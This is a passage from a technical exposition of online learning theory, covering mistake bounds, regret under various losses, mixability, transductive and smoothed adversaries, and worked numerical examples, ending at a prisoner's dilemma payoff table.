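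Filmus and colleagues removed the dependence on $T$ by extending Littlestone's trees. A class *$k$-shatters* a tree if every branch agrees with some hypothesis except in at most $k$ places. The *$k$-Littlestone dimension* $L_k(H)$ is the depth of the deepest complete tree that $H$ $k$-shatters, and it equals the best mistake bound for a deterministic learner. For a randomised learner, the best bound is half the largest average branch length among $k$-shattered trees, as it was for $k=0$.

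The optimal deterministic learner gives each hypothesis a budget of $k$ errors. When a label arrives, the learner subtracts one from the budget of every hypothesis that disagrees with it, deleting those whose budget was already zero. Before each prediction, the learner computes the budgets that would remain after each possible label, and predicts the label that would leave the larger dimension. If the prediction is wrong, the dimension falls by at least one, for the same reason as in the Standard Optimal Algorithm.

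Take the single-point functions on the natural numbers again, with $k=1$. At a new point $x$ the learner predicts 0. If the label is 1, the learner has made a mistake, $h_x$ may still err once, and no other function may err again. The adversary's best move is then to present $x$ again.

- If the label is now 0, $h_x$ has used up its budget as well. The learner faces the whole class with no errors allowed, which costs it at most one more mistake.
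- If the label is 1, every function except $h_x$ is gone. That function may err once, which again costs the learner at most one mistake.

A possible mistake in the second round brings the total to 3, which equals $d+2k$, the lower bound that Littlestone and Warmuth proved for every class.

For a class in general, the optimal randomised loss is

$$k+\Theta\bigl(\sqrt{kd}+d\bigr).$$

To prove the upper bound, let $M$ be the optimal loss. The adversary can force a loss of at least $M-1$ within $O(M)$ rounds. For a game of that length, the theorem of Alon and colleagues gives $M\le k+O(\sqrt{dM})$, and solving for $M$ yields the formula.

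The lower bound has two cases. When $k\le d$, half of $d+2k$ is already large enough. When $k>d$, the adversary plays the block strategy for $k$ rounds, which forces a regret of order $\sqrt{kd}$. The best hypothesis has then made $b\le k$ mistakes, and the adversary uses the remaining $k-b$ errors so that the learner also loses nearly $k-b$. If the learner does not know $k$, combining learners for all values of $k$ gives a loss of at most $k+O(\sqrt{kd\log(k\log d)}+d)$.

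Rounding the randomised learner's predictions at most doubles its loss, so the optimal deterministic bound is

$$L_k(H)=2k+\Theta(d)+O\bigl(\sqrt{kd}\bigr).$$

Filmus and colleagues present this as the answer to an open question that Auer and Long (1999) had studied in *Structural Results About On-Line Learning Models with and Without Queries*. The older upper bound was $(2+2.5\varepsilon)k+O\bigl(\tfrac1\varepsilon\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\bigr)d$ for any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/20. A small $\varepsilon$ brings the factor on $k$ close to 2 but raises the factor on $d$. If $k$ is much larger than $d$, the best choice of $\varepsilon$ leaves an excess over $2k$ of order $\sqrt{kd\log(k/d)}$, and the new bound removes the logarithm.

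### Pools and classes compared

In these formulas $d$ stands where $\log N$ stands for a pool of free experts.

| Setting | $N$ free experts | Class of dimension $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect expert, deterministic learner | $\lfloor\log_2N\rfloor$ mistakes | $d$ mistakes |
| Perfect expert, randomised learner | about $\tfrac12\log_2N$ | between $d/2$ and $d$ |
| Best expert errs $k$ times, regret | $\Theta(\sqrt{k\log N}+\log N)$ | $\Theta(\sqrt{kd}+d)$ |
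| $T$ rounds, regret | order $\sqrt{T\log N}$ | order $\sqrt{dT}$ |

The two columns correspond because $N$ free experts form a class, the $N$ coordinate functions, with Littlestone dimension $\lfloor\log_2N\rfloor$. For a deterministic learner with a perfect expert, the columns match exactly. In the other rows, $d$ determines the optimal value only up to a constant factor. For example, classes of two and three free experts both have $d=1$, but the optimal regret is $0.399\sqrt T$ for two and $0.532\sqrt T$ for three.

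The constants also differ for large $d$. The class of all functions on $d$ points has the same dimension as $2^d$ free experts, but it is easier. At each point let $s$ be the number of 1s minus the number of 0s seen there, and let the learner predict $\tfrac12+cs$, cut off at 0 and 1, with $c=\tfrac12\sqrt{d/T}$. To bound its regret, let $\varphi$ be the function with $\varphi(0)=1/(8c)$ and slope $cs$, cut off at $\pm\tfrac12$. It is never below $|s|/2$, which is what the best function gains at that point compared with predicting 1/2. In each round $\varphi$ rises by at most $c/2$ more than the learner gains. The regret is therefore at most

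$$\frac{d}{8c}+\frac{cT}{2}=\tfrac12\sqrt{dT}.$$

Against $2^d$ free experts, an adversary can force nearly $\sqrt{T\ln(2^d)/2}\approx0.589\sqrt{dT}$ when $d$ is large and $T$ much larger.

The parallel fails for proper learners. With a perfect expert, their optimal loss is about $\ln N$ for $N$ free experts, but Chase and Mehalel showed that it grows like $d\log T$ on some infinite classes.

### More than two labels

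Often the outcome has more than two possible values, as when the learner must name a species or a word. Amit Daniely, Sivan Sabato, Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz extended the Littlestone dimension to this case. Each node of the mistake tree still has two branches, but they may carry any two different labels, and the pair can vary from node to node. If the class contains a perfect hypothesis, the best deterministic mistake bound is again the dimension $d$.

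Regret is harder to bound, because a prediction can now be changed to any of the other labels, and the pool needs an expert for each choice. With $K$ labels the pool grows to about $(TK)^d$ experts and the regret bound grows to order $\sqrt{dT\log(TK)}$, which is infinite when there are infinitely many labels.

*Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence* (2023) solved the problem with experts that use the outcomes. The expert for a set $I$ of rounds always predicts what the Standard Optimal Algorithm would from its current version space, and it deletes the hypotheses that disagree with the outcome only in the rounds in $I$. For any $h$, let $I$ be the rounds in which $h$ is right and the expert is wrong. Each update in these rounds keeps $h$ and lowers the dimension, so there are at most $d$ of them. The expert therefore makes at most $d$ more mistakes than $h$, and the regret is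 at most $d+\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$, with the same $N$ as for two labels. For $d=3$ and $T=10{,}000$ this is 362, whatever the number of labels.

This bound contains the same logarithm as the one from 2009, and the method of Alon and colleagues does not carry over directly. That method requires two experts that approximate the same hypothesis to be close to each other. Here an approximating expert errs in few of the rounds in which $h$ is right, but it may be right in thousands of rounds in which $h$ is wrong, so two such experts can have very different records of mistakes. One could instead replace each hypothesis with the yes-or-no function that indicates whether it errs, but the resulting class can have infinite Littlestone dimension even if $d=1$.

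In October 2026 Ashkezari and Ben-David (2026), in *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces*, removed the logarithm. For every class of finite dimension $d\ge1$, with any set of labels, the optimal regret is

$$\Theta\bigl(\min\{T,\sqrt{dT}\}\bigr).$$

They keep the pool from 2023 but weight each expert in proportion to $m^{-|I|}$ for a whole number $m$. The case $d=1$ shows why this helps. The expert that never updates gets weight 1, and each of the $T$ experts that update once gets weight $1/m$, for a total of $1+T/m$. For any $h$, if the expert that never updates misses fewer than $m$ of the rounds in which $h$ is right, it is a good approximation of $h$. If it misses $m$ or more, the $m$ experts that update in one of the first $m$ of those missed rounds are good approximations. Each has missed at most $m$ rounds in which $h$ is right by the time it updates, and afterwards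 it copies $h$, the only hypothesis left in its version space. Together these $m$ experts have weight 1. In both cases the good approximations have at least $1/(1+T/m)$ of the total weight. With $T=10{,}000$ and $m=100$ this is about 1%, whereas with equal weights a single expert out of 10,001 has only 0.01%.

The other new step limits how often an approximating expert can be right when $h$ is wrong. The minimax theorem lets Ashkezari and Ben-David assume that the adversary announces the probabilities of the next label before the learner moves. The learner's best reply is to follow the expert most likely to be right. No expert can beat this reply on average, so an expert is unlikely to get far ahead of the learner. If $h$ does at least as well as the learner, then an expert that is rarely wrong when $h$ is right, but often right when $h$ is wrong, would be far ahead of both. So, except in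 rare cases, the experts that approximate $h$ are close to each other, and chaining works again.

The learner in the theorem still mixes the predictions of a finite pool, and its guarantee holds on every sequence. It computes its weights by solving the game backwards from the last round, so they have no simple formula like the one for exponential weights.

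## Losses that allow bounded regret

Under the loss $|p-y|$, the regret grows like $0.399\sqrt T$ even with two experts and an optimal learner. This happens because the loss is linear in $p$, so averaging the predictions of two disagreeing experts gives exactly the average of their losses. Under a loss that curves upwards, it gives a smaller loss than that average. For several common losses of this kind, the regret stays below a fixed number however long the game lasts. In this section the experts, like the learner, may predict any probability between 0 and 1.

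### Log loss and the Bayesian mixture

Under log loss, a forecaster's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. If it gives probability $p$ to outcome 1, its loss is $-\ln p$ when the outcome is 1 and $-\ln(1-p)$ when the outcome is 0. With $p = 0.9$, these losses are 0.11 and 2.30. A forecaster that is certain and wrong has infinite loss.

Let $L_{t,i}$ be expert $i$'s total log loss after $t$ rounds. In round $t$, the Bayesian mixture gives expert $i$ the weight $\frac1Ne^{-L_{t-1,i}}$ and predicts the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. The factor $e^{-L_{t-1,i}}$ is the probability that expert $i$ gave to all the outcomes so far. If one expert, drawn uniformly at random, generated the outcomes, then by Bayes' rule the weights are proportional to each expert's probability of being that one. The bound below does not assume that any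 expert generated the outcomes.

Let $W_t$ be the total weight after round $t$, with $W_0=1$, and let $q_{t,i}$ be the probability that expert $i$ gave to the outcome of round $t$. The mixture gave that outcome the probability

$$\frac{\sum_i\frac1Ne^{-L_{t-1,i}}\,q_{t,i}}{W_{t-1}}=\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}},$$

so its loss in the round is $\ln W_{t-1}-\ln W_t$. Over $T$ rounds these differences cancel and leave $-\ln W_T$. Since $W_T$ contains the term $\frac1Ne^{-L_{T,i}}$, the mixture's total loss is at most

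$$L_{T,i}+\ln N\qquad\text{for every expert }i.$$

These are exponential weights with $\eta=1$. In the proof for the loss $|p-y|$, every round added a term $\eta^2/8$, and those terms led to the $\sqrt T$ in the regret bound. Here the loss equals the drop in $\ln W$ exactly, so no such terms accumulate and the learner has no rate to tune.

Suppose that A, B and C from the five-round example assign outcome 1 a probability of 0.8 where they predicted 1 and 0.2 where they predicted 0. A's log loss is 2.50 and the mixture's is 3.53. The regret is 1.02, which is below the bound of $\ln3\approx1.10$.

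Under log loss, no learner can guarantee regret below $\ln N$ once $2^T\ge N$. Suppose each expert predicts a different sequence with certainty. The learner's probability for a sequence is the product of the probabilities it gives to the successive outcomes, and these products add up to 1 over all $2^T$ sequences. The learner therefore gives at least one of the experts' $N$ sequences a probability of at most $1/N$. On that sequence it loses at least $\ln N$, while the expert that predicted it loses nothing.

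Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi point out that prediction under log loss is formally equivalent to data compression. A forecaster that assigns probability $P$ to a sequence can be turned into a code that stores the sequence in about $-\log_2P$ bits. Someone who knew the best expert in advance could store the sequence by writing that expert's number in $\log_2N$ bits and then using that expert's code. The mixture's code is just as short, and using it doesn't require knowing which expert is best.

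### Halving as a count of bits

Now suppose the experts predict only 0 or 1, with certainty, and one of them is perfect. In the mixture, an expert keeps its weight of $1/N$ until its first error and has weight 0 afterwards. The mixture therefore gives the outcome of round $t$ a probability equal to the share $s_t$ of surviving experts that predicted it. The log loss in bits, $\log_2(1/s_t)$, is the *surprise* of the outcome. It is 0 if all the survivors predicted the outcome and 1 if half of them did. By the same cancellation, the surprises add up to at most $\log_2N$ bits.

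The halving algorithm errs only when at most half of the survivors predicted the outcome, so each mistake uses at least one bit. Counting bits therefore gives the bound of $\log_2N$ mistakes again, and it also accounts for experts eliminated in rounds without a mistake. In the run with eight experts, for example, eliminating one expert in a correctly predicted round would have used 0.19 of the 3 bits and left too few for three mistakes.

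The same argument applies to two randomised learners for the perfect-expert case, because bounding the loss per bit also bounds the total loss.

| Learner | Loss if a share $s$ predicted the outcome | Most it loses per bit | Bound for 1,024 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1 if $s<\frac12$, at most 1 if $s=\frac12$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Random survivor | $1-s\le\ln(1/s)$ | 0.69 | 6.9 |
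| Majority with probability $1+\log_4x$ | at most $\frac12\log_2(1/s)$ | 0.5 | 5 |

*Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory* (Haussler, Kearns and Schapire, 1994) applies this reasoning to averages. Suppose each expert is equally likely to be the perfect one, and the survivors' predictions split them into shares $s$ and $1-s$. Halving then errs with probability $\min(s,1-s)$. The expected surprise is the entropy $-s\log_2s-(1-s)\log_2(1-s)$, which is at least twice as large. This proves again that halving makes at most $\frac12\log_2N$ mistakes on average.

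The Weighted Majority bound follows from the same sum. Let an expert who predicts 1 state the probability $1/(1+\beta)$, and one who predicts 0 state $\beta/(1+\beta)$. Each error then multiplies an expert's weight by $\beta$ relative to the experts who were right, so rounding the mixture gives the weighted vote. Apply the mixture only to the $M$ rounds in which the vote errs. It gives each of these outcomes a probability of at most 1/2 and loses at least $\ln2$ per round. The best expert loses $\ln(1+\beta)$ per round, plus $\ln(1/\beta)$ for each of its at most $k$ errors. Hence

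$$M\ln2\le M\ln(1+\beta)+k\ln\frac1\beta+\ln N,$$

and solving for $M$ gives the earlier bound. *Competitive On-line Linear Regression* describes the Bayesian mixture and Weighted Majority as special cases of one method, Vovk's aggregating algorithm.

### Mixable losses

The aggregating algorithm carries the log-loss proof over to other losses. Write $\ell(p,y)$ for the loss of the prediction $p$ when the outcome is $y$, and let $v_i$ be expert $i$'s share of the total weight when the weights are $e^{-\eta L_{t-1,i}}$. In each round the learner looks for a prediction $p$ with

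$$e^{-\eta\,\ell(p,y)}\;\ge\;\sum_iv_i\,e^{-\eta\,\ell(x_{t,i},y)}\qquad\text{for both }y=0\text{ and }y=1 .$$

A loss is *$\eta$-mixable* if, for all weights and all advice, the learner can make a prediction whose loss is at most $\frac1\eta(\ln W_{t-1}-\ln W_t)$ whatever the outcome, where $W_t$ is the experts' total weight after round $t$. Summing over rounds cancels the intermediate terms and bounds the regret by $\frac1\eta\ln N$ at any horizon.

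Each prediction $p$ gives a point $(e^{-\eta\ell(p,0)},\, e^{-\eta\ell(p,1)})$, and these points form a curve. The two right-hand sides of the condition are the coordinates of the weighted average of the experts' points. To satisfy the condition, the learner needs a point on the curve that is at least as far right and at least as high as this average. Such a point always exists if the curve is straight or bulges away from the origin. For log loss with $\eta=1$, the points are $(1-p,\,p)$, which form a straight line, and the only prediction that works is the weighted average of the experts' predictions.

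Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1994), in *Tight worst-case loss bounds for predicting with expert advice*, turned this picture into a formula. With $\ell_0(z)=\ell(z,0)$ and $\ell_1(z)=\ell(z,1)$, the smallest possible constant $1/\eta$ is the largest value over $0<z<1$ of

$$\frac{\ell_0'(\ell_1')^2-\ell_1'(\ell_0')^2}{\ell_0'\ell_1''-\ell_1'\ell_0''} .$$

For log loss the fraction is 1 everywhere. For square loss, $(p-y)^2$, it is $2z(1-z)$, which has its maximum of $\frac12$ at $z=1/2$. The best rate is therefore $\eta=2$, and the regret is at most $\frac12\ln N$.

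For square loss, the learner's prediction is no longer the weighted average. With $\Delta_y=-\frac12\ln\sum_iv_ie^{-2(x_{t,i}-y)^2}$, the learner may predict any $p$ between $1-\sqrt{\Delta_1}$ and $\sqrt{\Delta_0}$. Suppose two experts with weights 2/7 and 5/7 predict 0 and 0.7. The average is 0.5, but the learner must predict more than 0.52. If experts with weights 5/7 and 2/7 predict 0.3 and 1, the average is again 0.5, but the learner must predict less than 0.48. A learner that predicts the average is guaranteed only a regret of at most $2\ln N$, four times the optimum.

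Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, tested the aggregating algorithm and the averaging learner on bookmakers' odds. They used the Brier loss, which extends square loss to several outcomes and equals $2(p-y)^2$ for two. On 6,473 English football matches with eight bookmakers as experts, the aggregating algorithm's regret to the best bookmaker stayed within its guaranteed bound of $\ln8\approx2.08$. On 10,087 tennis matches with four bookmakers, its largest regret came close to its bound of $\ln4$. The averaging learner's largest regret on the tennis matches was about twice as high and exceeded $\ln4$.

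Vovk and Zhdanov also prove a theorem by Chris Watkins on when bounded regret is possible. If $\eta^*$ is the largest rate at which a loss is mixable, the smallest regret bound that a learner can guarantee for all horizons is $\ln N/\eta^*$. If the loss is not mixable at any rate, there is no such bound.

### Where the square root comes from

The loss $|p-y|$, which is the expected number of mistakes, is not mixable for any learning rate $\eta$. Its points $(e^{-\eta p},e^{-\eta(1-p)})$ have coordinates whose product is always $e^{-\eta}$, so they lie on a hyperbola that bulges towards the origin. With two equally weighted experts who predict 0 and 1, the learner would need both coordinates to be at least $(1+e^{-\eta})/2$. The prediction $p=1/2$ makes both equal to $e^{-\eta/2}$, which is smaller, and any other prediction does worse on one of the outcomes. A learner that can only predict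 0 or 1 does worse still, because it can reach only the two end points of the curve.

The learner can still aggregate if it accepts a bound of $c\,(\eta k+\ln N)$ with $c$ larger than $1/\eta$. Vovk found that $c=1/\bigl(2\ln\frac{2}{1+e^{-\eta}}\bigr)$ is enough, which gives half the Weighted Majority bound. For small $\eta$, $c\eta$ is about $1+\eta/4$, so the regret is about $\eta k/4+(\ln N)/\eta$. With the best $\eta$, the regret is about $\sqrt{k\ln N}$, the leading term of the earlier bound for a known $k$.

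An adversary that tosses coins can exploit the same difference between losses. A fair coin decides every outcome, and each expert states $\frac12+h$ or $\frac12-h$ at random in every round. For large $N$, the best expert's total loss is by chance about $h\sqrt{2T\ln N}$ lower than the average expert's, under both square loss and $|p-y|$.

- Under $|p-y|$, every prediction loses 1/2 on average, whatever $h$ is. The adversary takes the largest value, $h=1/2$, and forces a regret of about $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$.
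- Under square loss, an expert loses $\frac14+h^2$ on average, while a learner that states 1/2 loses $\frac14$. The regret is about $h\sqrt{2T\ln N}-Th^2$. The best $h$ is $\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$, and the regret is then $\frac12\ln N$ for any large $T$.

With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the experts in the second case state probabilities of about 48% or 52%. If they stated more extreme probabilities, they would lose more than the best of them could gain by luck. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth use random experts of this kind for their lower bounds. They show that regret of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$ is unavoidable under any loss for which two different predictions are both optimal at some probability of rain.

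| Loss | Loss if the outcome is 1 | Regret bound | 1,000 experts, $T=10{,}000$ | 1,000 experts, $T=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $-\ln p$ | $\ln N$ | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Hellinger | $1-\sqrt p$ | $0.71\ln N$ | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Square | $(1-p)^2$ | $\frac12\ln N$ | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Mistakes | $1-p$ | $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ | 186 | 1,858 |

Log loss has no upper limit, so its regret is not in the same units as the others. Square loss and mistake loss both range from 0 to 1, so the difference between their regret bounds, 3.5 and 186, comes only from the shape of the loss.

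A curved loss makes the regret bound independent of $T$ only for a finite pool of experts. To compete with a smooth family of forecasters that has $m$ real parameters, a learner can round each parameter to a precision of about $1/\sqrt T$, as Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1998) explain in *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions*. This gives about $T^{m/2}$ experts and a log-loss regret of about $\frac m2\ln T$. When the experts are thresholds on $[0,1]$, the coin-tossing adversary described earlier forces linear regret even under log loss.

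### One forecaster for many losses

A weather service publishes one probability of rain for users with different losses. A user who only wants to know whether to expect rain rounds the forecast at 1/2 and counts mistakes, while another may judge it by square loss. Each user acts as if the forecast were the true probability. This makes sense if the user's loss is *proper*, meaning that no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probability. Log loss, square loss and the loss that rounds the forecast first are proper. The loss $|p-y|$ is not, because when the chance of rain is 70%, the best forecast is $p=1$.

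*Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) gives an algorithm for a single forecaster whose experts each choose their own loss function. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) adds the mistake loss. Its forecaster has regret of order $\log N$ under log loss and square loss, and simultaneously has regret of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$, up to factors of $\log T$, for users who count mistakes. The forecasts must be random, because a user who rounded deterministic forecasts would be a deterministic learner, and an adversary could force linear regret.

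*Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows why this randomness need not cause large regret under the other losses, in a simpler case where the benchmark is the best constant forecast instead of a pool of experts. In round $t$, the forecaster states the frequency of rain so far plus random noise with a standard deviation of order $1/\sqrt t$. Under square loss, the noise adds its variance to the expected loss, and these variances, of order $1/t$, sum to order $\ln T$. A suitable choice of noise also makes the rounded forecast identical to exponential weights over the two experts "always 0" and "always 1", with a rate of $1/\sqrt t$, so users who count mistakes have regret of order $\sqrt T$.

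A forecaster cannot guarantee bounded regret to every user. Liu and colleagues prove that with only two experts, an adversary can force a regret of at least $T/12$ under some proper loss with values between 0 and 1. Users may act on the forecast at any cutoff $v$, for instance when the chance of rain reaches 37%, and each cutoff has its own proper loss. The adversary tosses a coin for each outcome and picks the advice by binary search, as it does against thresholds. Afterwards each expert has a cutoff at which it was right in every round, and the forecaster must have had a large loss at one of these two cutoffs. If all the losses must be mixable, with rates bounded away from zero, the best regret that one forecaster can guarantee for all of them grows like $T^{1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. The adversary still gains from choosing the loss after seeing the outcomes. For a finite list of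 mixable losses fixed in advance, the regret doesn't grow with $T$.

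## Weakening the adversary and changing the benchmark

In the games so far, the adversary chooses every input freely, and the learner sees each input only when it has to predict. Regret compares the learner with one fixed expert on the sequence that occurred. This adversary is strong enough to make even thresholds on $[0,1]$ unlearnable. Because the benchmark is so simple, a learner can also have low regret and still predict poorly.

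### Inputs known in advance

In *transductive* online learning, the adversary shows the learner the whole list of points $x_1,\dots,x_T$ before the first round. The labels still arrive one at a time, and some hypothesis fits them all. Hanneke, Moran and Shafer (2023), in *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning*, give the example of an airport that has to choose each day between a regular and an extended shift at passport control. The airport knows its flight schedule long beforehand, but not which days will be busy.

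Thresholds show why the list helps the learner. Without it, the adversary can pick each point after choosing the previous label, so it can use binary search to force a mistake in every round. An adversary who has to show the list first must include points for both possible labels at every step. Suppose it lists the points 1 to 7 in the order 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7 and contradicts the learner at 4. If the label there is 1, the label at 6 must also be 1, so the learner gets 6 right. The adversary can contradict the learner again at 2, and then at either 1 or 3, which makes three mistakes in seven rounds.

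Forcing $M$ mistakes this way takes $2^M-1$ points. No shorter list can force $M$ mistakes, because thresholds can label $T$ points in only $T+1$ ways, and halving over these labelings makes at most $\lfloor\log_2(T+1)\rfloor$ mistakes. For a million points, that is 19 mistakes instead of a million. If the points came in increasing order, a learner that predicts 0 until the first 1 appears, and 1 afterwards, would make at most one mistake.

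Fixing the list of points in advance weakens the adversary only if the learner knows the list. If the points are revealed one at a time, the adversary is as strong as before, because it can simulate a deterministic learner beforehand (Chase, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025, *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning*).

Hanneke and colleagues prove that when the learner knows the points in advance, the optimal number of mistakes for any class grows in one of three ways.

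| VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | Mistakes in $T$ rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | infinite | $T$ | all functions on the natural numbers |
| finite | infinite | order $\log T$ | thresholds on $[0,1]$ |
| finite | finite | bounded | single-point functions |

The upper bound in the middle row again comes from halving over the patterns. If the VC dimension is $v$ and $T\ge v$, there are at most $(eT/v)^v$ of them. Intervals on the real line produce 500,501 patterns on 1,000 points, so the learner makes at most 18 mistakes. For the lower bound, by a theorem from model theory, a class of infinite Littlestone dimension contains arbitrarily long lists of points on which some of its functions behave like thresholds. The adversary presents such a list in the order used above. No class therefore has a growth rate between a constant and $\log T$.

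If no hypothesis has to be perfect, the optimal regret is between order $\sqrt{vT}$ and order $\sqrt{vT\log(T/v)}$. For thresholds on 10,000 points known in advance, exponential weights over the label patterns that thresholds can produce has a regret of at most 215. If the learner doesn't know the points in advance, an adversary can force a regret of 5,000.

### How much the list saves when d is finite

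An optimal learner makes at most $d$ mistakes on a class of finite Littlestone dimension $d$, whether or not it sees the list of points in advance. For the class of all functions on $d$ points, seeing the list does not reduce the worst-case number of mistakes. In 1995 Shai Ben-David, Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour asked how much the list can help at most, and showed that the adversary can still force at least order $\log\log d$ mistakes on every class of dimension $d$. Later work raised this lower bound to $\sqrt{\log d}$ and then to $\log d$. In 2025 Chase and colleagues raised it to $\sqrt d$ and constructed, for every $d$, a class on which a learner with the list makes at most order $\sqrt d$ mistakes.

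Their lower bound can be understood by counting bits. The adversary uses $2^d$ hypotheses, one for each branch of a mistake tree, so the learner needs $d$ bits to single out the right one. At each point on the list, the adversary checks how the surviving hypotheses split. If the smaller side holds at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them, the adversary contradicts the learner; otherwise it announces the majority's label. With $\varepsilon=2^{-c\sqrt d}$ for a suitable constant $c$, each mistake gives the learner at most $c\sqrt d$ bits, and the rounds without a mistake give it very few bits in total. The adversary can choose a list of length $2^{\Theta(\sqrt d)}$ that determines all $d$ bits whatever the learner predicts. The learner therefore makes at least order $\sqrt d$ mistakes.

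The matching class relies on labels that carry information but are easy to guess. For example, guessing a number below 64 one binary digit at a time can lead to six mistakes. If the number is instead written as a row of 64 digits with a single 1, always guessing 0 leads to only one. The class has one function for each branch of a tree of depth $d$. On its own branch, the function takes the labels that branch requires. Its values at all other nodes are chosen at random when the class is built, and each is 1 with a small probability $2^{-k}$.

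Labels away from the true branch are nearly always 0, so the learner predicts them correctly and still learns something from each. A rare 1 causes a mistake but reveals $k$ bits, so the adversary can force on the order of $d/k$ mistakes away from the branch. It can force about $k/2$ more on the true branch near the top of the tree, where there are too few other nodes to reveal the function. The total has the smallest order when $k$ is about $\sqrt d$.

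### Smoothed inputs

Against thresholds, the adversary needs extreme precision. After 30 rounds of binary search it has to place its next point in a gap less than a billionth wide, so any measurement error would ruin its strategy. Smoothed analysis builds in such errors by having the adversary pick a distribution in each round, from which the point is drawn at random. The distribution is $\sigma$-*smooth* if it gives no set more than $1/\sigma$ times the probability that the uniform distribution gives it. With $\sigma=1$ every point is uniformly random. With $\sigma=0.01$ the adversary can crowd all its points into an interval of length 0.01, but not into a shorter one.

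This makes thresholds easy to learn. Let $w$ be the width of the gap between the largest point labeled 0 and the smallest labeled 1, and let the learner predict by comparing each point with the middle of the gap.

- The learner can err only on a point inside the gap, and each mistake at least halves $w$. It therefore makes at most $\log_2(T/\sigma)+1$ mistakes while $w$ is above $\sigma/T$.
- A point falls into the gap with probability at most $w/\sigma$. Once $w$ is at most $\sigma/T$, this is at most $1/T$ per round, so the learner expects at most one more mistake.

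For $\sigma=0.01$ and 10,000 rounds the total is at most 22.

Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, prove that the VC dimension $v$ determines what is learnable in this setting, even if the adversary chooses each distribution after seeing all the previous rounds. In long games the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{vT\log(T/(v\sigma))}$, up to smaller factors, and for some classes an adversary can force order $\sqrt{vT\log(1/(v\sigma))}$. Their learner runs exponential weights on a finite pool that contains, for every hypothesis, a stand-in that differs from it on only a small part of the domain. The risk is that the adversary steers its points into the regions where a hypothesis and its stand-in differ.

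To rule this out, the proof compares the adversary's points with uniform ones. Suppose the adversary draws uniformly from a set $S$ containing a share $\sigma$ of the domain. If many uniform points are drawn, one picked at random from those that land in $S$ has exactly the same distribution as the adversary's point. With $\sigma=0.01$ and 2,000 uniform points per round, the chance that no point lands in $S$ in at least one of 10,000 rounds is below 1 in 50,000. The adversary's points therefore almost certainly lie inside a collection of independent uniform points. Adding points cannot reduce the number of disagreements, and standard theory shows that this number is small for independent points.

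Any fixed base distribution can replace the uniform one. A learner that doesn't know the base can still learn every class of finite VC dimension, but with a weaker guarantee. For example, an adversary can run its binary search against a deterministic learner for 100 rounds and then choose the base to be uniform on the 100 points it used. Showing those points in the same order is a 0.01-smooth strategy that forces 100 mistakes, while a learner that knew the 100 points would make at most 6. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (2024) gives a regret bound for learners that don't know the base and uses thresholds to show that the bound is tight up to logarithmic factors.

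Smoothness is only one way to restrict the adversary. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) limits the adversary to an arbitrary set of distributions and determines which sets make a given class learnable. For linear classifiers and some other natural classes, the learner doesn't need to know the set. *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (2026) studies which sets make every class of finite VC dimension learnable.

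### Independent data

A stronger assumption is that all rounds are independent draws from one distribution. Independence alone does not lower the regret. The coin-tossing experts that force regret of about $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ are independent from round to round, and the regret arises because the best of them is ahead only by chance.

The regret can stay bounded when one expert is clearly better. Suppose that, independently in each round, one expert errs with probability 0.4 and the other 999 with probability 0.5, and that the learner follows whoever has made the fewest mistakes so far. By Hoeffding's inequality, a given worse expert is level with or ahead of the best one after $t$ rounds with probability at most $e^{-t/200}$. The probability that any of the 999 is level or ahead is therefore at most $999\,e^{-t/200}$, which drops below 1 after about 1,380 rounds and then shrinks quickly. Summing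 over all rounds shows that the learner follows a worse expert fewer than 1,600 times on average, and each time adds 0.1 expected mistakes. Its regret is therefore at most about 160, however long the game lasts, whereas the worst-case bound for a million rounds is 1,858.

For a gap of $\Delta$ between the best expert and the rest, the same calculation gives regret of order $(\ln N)/\Delta$. The bound is useful only when $\Delta$ is well above $\sqrt{\ln N/T}$, because with a smaller gap the learner can't tell the best expert from a lucky one within $T$ rounds. Following the leader is deterministic, so if the data are not independent, an adversary can force linear regret.

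### When every expert is bad

Regret doesn't measure how good the benchmark is. If each of 1,000 experts errs in at least 60% of 10,000 rounds, a learner with regret 186 may lose 6,186 or more, while one that ignores the experts and always predicts 1/2 loses 5,000.

In this case the learner can improve the guarantee by adding, for each expert, a second one who always predicts the opposite. Doubling the pool raises the regret bound only from 186 to 195, and the opposites err in at most 40% of the rounds, so the learner loses at most 4,195. If the experts are right about half the time, however, their opposites are no better, and low regret guarantees only that the learner does not do much worse than they do.

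### When outcomes react to the learner

Regret is also calculated as if the outcomes would have been the same whatever the learner predicted. This is true of the weather but not of an opponent who reacts to the learner's moves. The regret bounds still hold against such an opponent, but low regret may no longer mean that the learner did nearly as well as it would have by following the best expert throughout.

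In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one expert always advises the learner to cooperate and another always advises it to defect. The opponent plays tit for tat, cooperating in round 1 and then copying the learner's previous move.

| Learner's move | Gain if the opponent cooperates | Gain if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.6 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 0.2 |

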